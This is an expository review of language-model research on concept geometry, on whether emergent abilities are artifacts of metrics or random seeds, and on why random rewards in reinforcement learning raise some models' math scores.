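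A reader suspected that the words were not random enough because ChatGPT had chosen them, so the reader drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead. The random categories still formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the center than those of the animal categories. The size of a simplex may therefore be a better indicator of meaning than its shape. In a longer version of the critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues report that random, untrained unembedding vectors have the same geometry after whitening.

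Kiho Park replied in the comments that the plot of joy and sadness had used a vector for sadness and one for all emotions, but none for joy. When vectors for both joy and sadness were estimated, the cosine between them was 0.2246, and the cosine between sadness and their difference was 0.6818, far from a right angle. Park and colleagues also argued that the two emotions need not be opposites, because some contexts, such as a sentence that begins "She was overcome with", make both more likely.

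Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and described the new ones that the team had since added. They show that the dimension of the space explains only some of the right angles. Three unrelated vectors would put "animal" at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". They would not put it at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". If a parent vector p and a child vector c are unrelated and equally long, then

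p · (c − p) ≈ −p · p

and the cosine is about −0.71. When the team gave each category a random parent, the cosines were indeed not zero.

The shuffled baseline was harder to beat. The team shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that each category became a random collection of vectors but every child's words still belonged to its parent. The right angles remained. Simple averages show why. Suppose a parent category has 100 words whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and a child category contains 20 of them. If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

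p · p = 100 × (1/100)² = 1/100

p · c = 20 × (1/100) × (1/20) = 1/100

The two are equal, so p · (c − p) is exactly zero. The right angle comes from using the same words twice, not from their meaning.

The team then split the words so that the overlap between parent and child could no longer produce the right angles. They disappeared in the shuffled data but remained in the real data, which is good evidence that training produced them. This may add little to another of the paper's findings, though. Park and colleagues had already shown that a vector estimated from some of a category's words also picks out held-out words from that category, and that this fails after shuffling. If all animal words, including mammals, extend about equally far along the "animal" vector, the step from "animal" to "mammal" has to be at right angles to it.

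The critics acknowledged that the new shuffling controls were much better but remained concerned about what the geometry means for steering a model. The simplices have less support. Park replied that the theory predicts more than a simplex, because the words in each category should cluster at that category's corner of the simplex. He conceded that in practice the words are somewhat spread out.

The evidence also covers only part of a language model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method handles only single-token concepts, excluding names like "Babe Ruth", and proposes a way to study multi-token concepts across layers.

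*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the hierarchy. It uses how often words appear near each other in text to predict that the main directions of variation will separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. This pattern does not require concepts to be at exact right angles, and it appears both in large language models and in word2vec, a much simpler 2013 method that learns word vectors from nearby words. Word2vec vectors would therefore be a useful baseline for finding out what a large language model adds to the geometry of its concepts.

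## Sudden abilities: the choice of metric and the luck of the seed

Vision and language models become more alike gradually as they grow, but some abilities have seemed to appear all at once. In these cases, every small model in a family fails a test that a larger one then passes. If dangerous abilities can arrive this way, tests on today's models give little warning of what the next one will be able to do.

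Two null models can produce sudden jumps in ability even though nothing changes abruptly at a particular model size. In the first, models improve smoothly with size, but a harsh scoring rule hides their early progress. In the second, whether a training run learns the ability depends on the random seed, so a researcher who trains only one model per size can mistake a lucky run for an effect of size.

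### The evidence in 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't. They said nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

The examples come from older models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion weights, and LaMDA models until the one with 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested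 that the architecture might be the cause, but PaLM later beat guessing with 540 billion weights and no such change of architecture.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring could explain the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, small models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. Wei and colleagues thought this explained only part of the pattern, because jumps also occurred on tasks with no intermediate steps that could earn partial credit. It was also impossible to tell from the probabilities at what model size a score would start to rise.

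### How exact match turns a gradual rise into a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the scoring explanation into a quantitative null model. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is

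p^L

The table shows the result for answers of five tokens.

| Probability that each token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls at a constant rate, while exact match barely moves at first and then climbs steeply.

To connect p with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights N, as it roughly does in practice. With a constant c and a negative exponent α,

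p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and exact match is

p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

Multiplying by L has the same effect as dividing N by L^(1/|α|). On the usual plot of scores against the logarithm of N, the five-token curve is therefore the one-token curve shifted to the right. With α = −0.5, a model needs 25 times as many weights to get five tokens right as often as a smaller model gets one right. Longer answers should then "emerge" at larger sizes. Wei and colleagues' list roughly matches this prediction, with GPT-3's three-digit sums emerging at 13 billion weights and its four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. The match is only rough because longer sums may also be harder digit by digit.

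Since the two curves have the same shape, the apparent sudden start must come partly from how researchers sample them. A model with p = 0.25 gets about one answer in a thousand exactly right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten. Researchers also had few models to test in each family. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next largest.

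### Tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers with different metrics. Exact match jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits. Token edit distance, which counts the tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right. Exact match also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

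Schaeffer and colleagues next found that at most 5 of the 39 preferred scores for BIG-Bench tasks showed any jumps. Two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps in a list that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This count needs to be compared with how many tasks use the two scores, because popular scores will produce most of the jumps whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. With about 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families, a researcher has some 88,000 chances to find a jump by accident (the paper rounds this up to about a million).

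Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on the LaMDA models, again with the answers fixed. They took tasks where the models' multiple-choice grade jumped and computed the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

Finally, they created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as network size increased. When the score counted only images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single characters, but abruptly when scored on getting every character in a short sequence right.

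A metric can therefore create a jump by itself, and for arithmetic it probably did. Jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain. On a single question, the grade flips from 0 to 1 when the model gives the right option a higher probability than the others. But a test averages hundreds of questions, and if they flipped at different model sizes, the average would rise gradually. The average jumps only if many questions flip at about the same size, which suggests a common cause. The answer format is one candidate, since a model that has not learned to choose among lettered options will fail all the questions, whatever it knows about history or law.

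### Bends that remain under continuous metrics

The Brier score can also improve without any progress on the task. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one of four options and is right a quarter of the time. Its Brier score is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. If it shifts to giving every option 25 percent, the score drops to 0.75, although its accuracy is still at chance. A smooth decline from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has become less overconfident.

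Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used this baseline of 0.75 in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tasks against pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token of the training text. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, when scores began to climb. On MMLU, for example, accuracy stayed around 25 percent while the loss was above 2.2.

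The team repeated the analysis on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score fell earlier, but it was no better than that of a uniform guess until the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size. If the loss of a model with N weights falls smoothly toward a floor L_∞,

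L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N₀ and α are constants and α is now positive, and if an ability stays at zero until the loss reaches η, then it first appears at

N = N₀ / (η − L_∞)^(1/α)

A smooth fall in loss thus produces a threshold in size, and training a smaller model on more text can move the threshold.

These results are good evidence against the idea that every flat stretch comes from a harsh metric. But the curves bend at the threshold and then climb gradually, so the change is less dramatic than the jumps of 2022. The four tasks are also less varied than they sound, since two are sets of exam questions and the other two are the same math problems in English and Chinese. The loss value of 2.2 does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

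### When only complete success counts

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the metric result might end the worry about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

For safety, an all-or-nothing metric is often the right one, because a computer attack with one wrong command may do nothing. If an attack takes 50 steps and a model completes each with probability 0.9, the whole attack succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per step, it succeeds 61 percent of the time. A smooth rise on a different metric is therefore little reassurance, since a modest improvement in each step can greatly increase the danger.

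An evaluator who tracks the smooth score, recording how often models complete each step, could see the change coming long before the first complete attack. Wei's reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, lists the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models as the first reason emergent abilities matter. Schaeffer and colleagues answer this for arithmetic, where wrong digits are easy to count. For a less familiar ability, a researcher first has to think of the ability, then find a measure that improves early and predicts complete success. The formula p^L also assumes that errors are independent and final, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

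### Why test scores are hard to forecast

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, that a continuous metric is often not enough. Using five families of models, they followed single questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks through each step of the scoring. The first step takes the probability of the right answer among all possible tokens, the second divides it by the total probability of the available options, and the last tests whether the right option has the highest probability.

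At each stage the team measured how closely each question's score correlated with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Once the team divided by the other options, only 40 percent did. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, and converting it to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

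Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the rest on one wrong option, that option gets 0.6 and the model answers incorrectly. For a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. They also tended to rise with the probability of the right answer, so part of a smooth rise in that probability may come from the model learning what kind of answer to expect, without learning which one is right.

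Jumps are only one kind of irregularity in scaling. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The rest included tasks with sudden gains, worsening performance, noisy results or no trend. The pattern often depended on the setup. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, partly because the two studies formatted the questions differently. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that extrapolation remains difficult even with carefully constructed metrics.

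A sudden change can still be predictable. Induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence, form abruptly during training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a simple formula for the number of training steps before they appear, based on the batch size (how many passages the model reads per step) and the length of each passage. In the average fit, doubling the batch size means they appear after about 28 percent fewer steps, and doubling the passage length means about a third fewer. Across six combinations of batch size and passage length and three seeds, the formula explained about 97 percent of the variation.

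### Hundreds of seeds for each size

All of this compares models of different sizes, usually with one training run for each. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (first released in February 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size, changing only the seed. For one task, adding long numbers, they used 200 seeds per size, trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits. For the other, counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds, trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60.

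At many network sizes, most runs fell into two groups: those that had learned a method that worked on longer problems, and those that had failed almost completely. Few runs fell in between. As the networks grew, the share of runs in the successful group increased.

This is enough to make the same task look smooth or abrupt. To rank the curves, Zhao and colleagues used breakthroughness, a BIG-Bench measure that divides the total change in the score by the typical change from one size to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same formula. Five scores that rise evenly from 0 to 0.96 have a breakthroughness of 4, while scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.95 and 0.96 have a breakthroughness of 96. On the counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve, and seed 205 the smoothest by a related measure.

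These two curves are the extremes of 250. Also, networks of different sizes start from unrelated weights even when they share a seed number, so each curve is a series of independent draws. Suppose that a run scores either 0 or 100 percent, and that the chance of scoring 100 at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average score then rises by a steady 20 points from each size to the next. But a researcher who trains one network per size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump, at a size that depends on luck. In most of the other cases, the curve goes up and down.

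In the addition experiments, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the average score rose more evenly. The share of runs above 20 percent accuracy and the average score of those runs also rose gradually, except for one jump between two and three layers. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when the team varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when it varied width. There is therefore a real size threshold below which no run does well. But the typical run still failed at that threshold, so someone who trained one network per size would probably have placed it too high.

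The luck of the seed can even make larger models look worse. As networks trained to count grew wider, their average accuracy fell and then recovered because the share of successful runs did the same. The successful runs themselves kept improving throughout.

### Are the two peaks an effect of the metric?

A harsh metric can also create two peaks in the distribution of scores. If runs have per-digit error rates between 10 percent and 0.1 percent, their exact-match scores on a 40-digit answer range from 1 percent to 96 percent. A broad spread of error rates would then produce scores clustered near both ends of the scale.

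Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously. The addition runs still formed two clusters at the sizes where accuracy had two peaks. In the counting runs, the failing group was more spread out. Scoring an answer by its worst token is still fairly severe, but it has no cutoff that would push intermediate runs to one end or the other.

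They also tested language models. Because training one from scratch 80 times would take too much compute, they took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions, then trained the whole model further on that mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10 percent, one group stayed near zero while another scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs did about as well as guessing or better.

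The failing models scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, because they did not produce a valid option. The split therefore mostly reflects the answer format, and only a few points of the score above 25 percent reflect knowledge of the subjects. The two groups remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution with p below 0.001. The general training loss of the same 80 runs had one smooth peak, so ordinary monitoring would not have revealed the two groups.

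The version with 1.5 billion weights no longer split at the 10 percent mixture. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but they also trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two. The extra training could account for some of the difference.

### What a mixture of two outcomes means for one model

The clearest case of two outcomes is a grammar experiment in which Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fit both rules, so a network can do perfectly in training with either one.

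Most three-layer networks got around 70 percent of the new sentences right and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks got 100 percent, and some got zero. The larger networks were more consistent, but which rule they followed still depended on the seed.

Here an average over seeds describes hardly any of the networks. If half the runs score 100 percent and half score zero, the average is 50 percent, and it may rise smoothly as models grow. But each run has either learned the grammatical rule or not, and the gap between the two groups is a real discontinuity. The seed null undermines a narrower inference, that a jump between two single runs marks the model size at which an ability becomes possible. It does not explain why a run ends up in one group or the other.

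A company usually trains only one model at its largest size, so it sees the result of only one random seed. An accurate forecast of the average across seeds could still be no help in predicting whether that model will have a dangerous ability. Tests on an earlier model trained with the same recipe would not establish this either.

Many abilities do not vary this much. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of grammar learning, compared three seeds under 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training setup. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and the gap was at most 0.16 in 90 percent of combinations. But three seeds are too few to rule out a rare second outcome. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73 percent of the time.

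It is also unclear whether luck matters less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagree about the next token. Late in training, larger models began to agree more again, but the smallest never did. The grammar networks, by contrast, were more divided at larger sizes. The two results are compatible because next-token agreement is averaged over ordinary text, and two models can agree on nearly all of it while following different rules in rare sentences.

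### Sudden learning within a run

Seeds also affect when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined saved versions of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights and ten seeds per size. On a task that required repeating a sequence of numbers, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten did at 160 million weights and at 410 million. The training step at which models succeeded varied with the seed, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

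Baherwani and colleagues counted a task as learned when the right token became the most likely one, which is again a cutoff. But the probability of that token also rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next, typically 1,000 training steps apart out of 143,000. To find out why, they took the attention patterns (which earlier tokens each head draws on) from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. Doing this for sixteen heads recovered most of the gain. The team had selected those heads for their effect on the same prediction, so a suitable null would repeat the selection on two neighboring versions between which no ability appeared.

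They then trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task with 16 outputs, each of which depended on a different set of three inputs. The loss on each output stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, in an order that changed with the seed. When the team biased the attention toward the right inputs from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once, so finding those inputs seems to be the slow part.

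This also bears on the metric argument. Schaeffer and colleagues infer from a smoothly falling loss that the chance of getting a token right in a given task rises smoothly too. But a language model's loss is an average over an enormous range of text, so it would still look smooth if the model learned thousands of small skills suddenly but at different times. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures during training, including vocabulary and word length, and argues that a metric with a cutoff could not have caused them. Neither study shows that sudden changes occur at a particular model size, since both follow individual models through training.

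### Forecasting from models that score near zero

Researchers still disagree about what to call these changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that rises smoothly under a finer metric should count as emergent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Some recent work instead examines whether researchers can forecast an ability before it appears.

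van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give small models part of the solution. One method shows them the beginning of a worked answer, and another shows the whole answer with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. A model that scores near zero unaided may succeed with half the words of the solution in view, and how much help it needs indicates how far it is from succeeding alone.

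They fit one formula to accuracy as a function of the logarithm of training compute, C, and the amount of help, H:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, L and A are its lower and upper limits after scaling, and F is a floor. Both β₁ and β₂ are positive, so extra help has the same effect as extra compute. To forecast the accuracy of a large model without help, one enters its compute and sets H to zero. Because of the floor, accuracy in the formula can stay flat and then start to rise at a definite point.

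The main test used Delphi, a series of language models trained with increasing amounts of compute, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With help from a stronger model, and using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the formula predicted the 25.9 percent accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, giving partial solutions in the prompt or using a stronger model reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

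So an ability may be predictable even when the score is flat and the metric is exact success. But the method requires a known task with worked solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues leave tests of dangerous abilities to future work.

The choice of seed also affected the forecasts. For most sizes, the team trained three models and averaged their scores. Over nine forecasts, the mean error was 3.3 points with these averages and 10.2 points with only the original seed at each size. There was only one model at the largest size, so the experiment could not show how much a second run would have differed from the forecast.

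## Reasoning gains from random rewards

Developers now usually train a language model further on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers can test whether the rewards for correct answers caused a rise in the model's mathematics scores by repeating the training with rewards assigned by coin toss, which serves as the null model. In 2025, a Qwen model gained almost three quarters as much from coin-toss rewards as from correct ones.

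### How training on checked answers works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of answers to one question, for example 16. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training method then raises the probability of answers that did better than the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. In the most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the push on answer i is proportional to its advantage:

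A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58.

When a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero. If a model is usually right, most of its rewarded answers will be right, but so will most of its unrewarded ones. Its score should therefore wander up and down.

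### Random labels in image networks

Researchers had used random training signals before. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes replacing the labels of training images with random ones while keeping all other settings the same. Standard networks fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images.

Networks' ability to fit random labels ruled out a common explanation of why they work on new data. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the classical account was that a network can effectively learn only simple rules, and that a simple rule which fits the training data will usually fit new data too. A network limited to simple rules could not have fitted random labels.

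A network can learn something useful from a random signal. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels sometimes helped networks learn from new images afterward, because they had learned properties of the images themselves. In other cases the training hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized.

### Five kinds of reward

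Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from 2024, with five different rewards and kept everything else the same. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
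| Incorrect | The original model's most common answer, only on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer written in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random also raised the score when the reward rate wasn't 50 percent. Rates of 70, 30 and even 0.1 percent eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points.

Among other model families, two versions of OLMo 2 improved significantly only with true rewards, and random, incorrect and format rewards usually failed to improve Llama models or made them worse. The gains also shrank on newer questions. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from true ones. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, true rewards had a clear advantage, and none of the other rewards added more than 4.5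 points.

Part of the gain on MATH-500 comes from a low starting score. The same team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points without any training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the base Qwen models score considerably lower with Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around each question. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least outscore the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt.

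### Strengthening an existing habit

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to training amplifying a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28 percent without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent.

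If nothing else had changed, that shift would have raised the score from 49 to about 59 percent, which is a little under half of the gain. The actual effect of switching could be larger or smaller, because the questions the model first answered without code may be harder or easier than the rest.

The team also changed the habit directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. When the team instead withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python", format rewards stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the explanation predicts. Incorrect rewards still produced the full gain on MATH-500, so code can't be the only habit involved. The team suggests that the model also learned to repeat itself less.

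### The clipping rule

If the rewards are random, something else must push the model toward its habits. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one batch of answers can change a token's probability. Once the probability has risen to 1.2 times its old value, further rewards have no effect, but penalties can still lower it. Once it has fallen to 0.8 times its old value, the reverse applies. With random rewards, clipping therefore pulls the token's probability back toward its old value from either side.

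The upper clipping limit has no effect on very likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach either limit, 0.4 or 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push its probability up. Over many updates, this favors whatever the model was already likely to write.

With clipping, random rewards raised the score by about 21 points. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways and saw no reliable gain, although some runs improved by luck. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they attribute the random-reward gains to clipping and write that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

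Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model. In their runs, scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

That ratio is inconclusive because the rest of the update is random and largely cancels over time, as in a random walk with drift. A steady push one seventeenth the size of the random steps would match their combined effect after about 17², or 289, steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The unclipped runs are better evidence, and they show that clipping may help random rewards work but isn't necessary. Without clipping, a distilled Llama model (one trained on the outputs of a stronger model) rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent before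 its training became unstable.

Clipping also makes a model's answers less varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found this effect under random rewards in many model families and treats the gains as a predictable result of it. But Chen and colleagues also saw gains in runs where the answers became more varied, so a loss of variety can't explain all of them.

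### Leaked questions

Benchmark questions circulate online with their solutions, so a model may have seen them in pretraining. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the questions word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent and answered 2.4 percent correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2 percent correctly. Qwen also completed 20 percent of the AIME questions from 2024 but none from 2025, which fits the much smaller gains on the 2025 edition.

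Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With true rewards, the model improved steadily and even surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these gains faded on the 10-step ones. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from recalling leaked answers.

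But these problems differ from those in MATH-500 in type as well as age. A model's reasoning habits may help with competition problems but not with long calculations involving fractions and powers. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in well-known benchmark questions were changed, which memorized answers alone would not explain.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of this recall inside the network. As they trained Qwen on incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 questions became more predictable to the model, while the full text became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Copying activations from the trained Qwen into the original, at layers up to about 20, also restored many correct answers, but the same procedure did almost nothing in Llama.

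Llama is a weak control because it had hardly any gain to restore. Yan and colleagues also counted every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked, so we can't use the activations to tell recall from a better habit. On LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of leakage, accuracy rose slightly on the same questions under true, incorrect and random rewards. They think this gain may come from better formatting and from abilities the model already had.

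### Gains on problems that cannot have leaked

Chen and colleagues offer model strength as an alternative to leakage. Suppose n of a group of G answers are correct. They define damage as the push toward correct answers that true rewards would give and random ones don't, which averages

n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or 2 are correct, so greater accuracy reduces the damage only when more than half of the answers are correct. Since random rewards give correct answers no reinforcement on average, the damage equals the entire contribution that true rewards would have made. The formula can explain why strong models lose less and fluctuate less, but not why any model should improve.

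In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the distilled Llama improved under random rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may also have contained the test questions, did not improve as much. Leakage of the test questions is therefore not enough to produce the gain. It could still be necessary, because they note signs of leakage in both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher.

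In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility by generating new grade-school arithmetic problems. They trained saved versions of OLMo 2, whose developers published its weights from many points in training. Early in pretraining, neither true nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, true rewards worked very well and random ones added little. The next stage, mid-training, uses more carefully chosen, task-focused text. Five billion tokens into it, random rewards raised the average score from 13.5 to about 40 percent, mostly because four of the eight runs ended between 59 and 77.5 percent.

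The effect was fragile. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

Mao and colleagues tested whether better answers explained the difference by training two versions of the model on the same written answers with the same random rewards. The later version, from mid-training, gained more regardless of which version had written the answers. With its own answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the version from the end of pretraining gained 2.9. With the earlier version's answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6.

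Another experiment replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, the score in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 percent. The model could not have learned to solve problems it never saw, so the training must have changed how it handled the task in general. This fits the habit explanation best, with leakage as an additional cause on old benchmarks such as MATH-500.

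### Corrupted reasoning traces

A similar null tests whether models learn to solve problems from the content of reasoning traces, the written steps a model produces before its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on traces unrelated to the problem, each followed by the correct solution. These models did about as well as transformers trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a right solution through invalid steps. *Position* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama and Qwen models in question answering, where training on incorrect traces with correct answers worked better than training on correct traces.

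The result doesn't hold everywhere. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) applies the test to grade-school math, using well-formed traces taken from other problems. As problems required more operations, the accuracy of the model trained on swapped traces fell sharply compared with that of models trained on correct traces. The content of the steps seems to matter more when a problem needs many of them.

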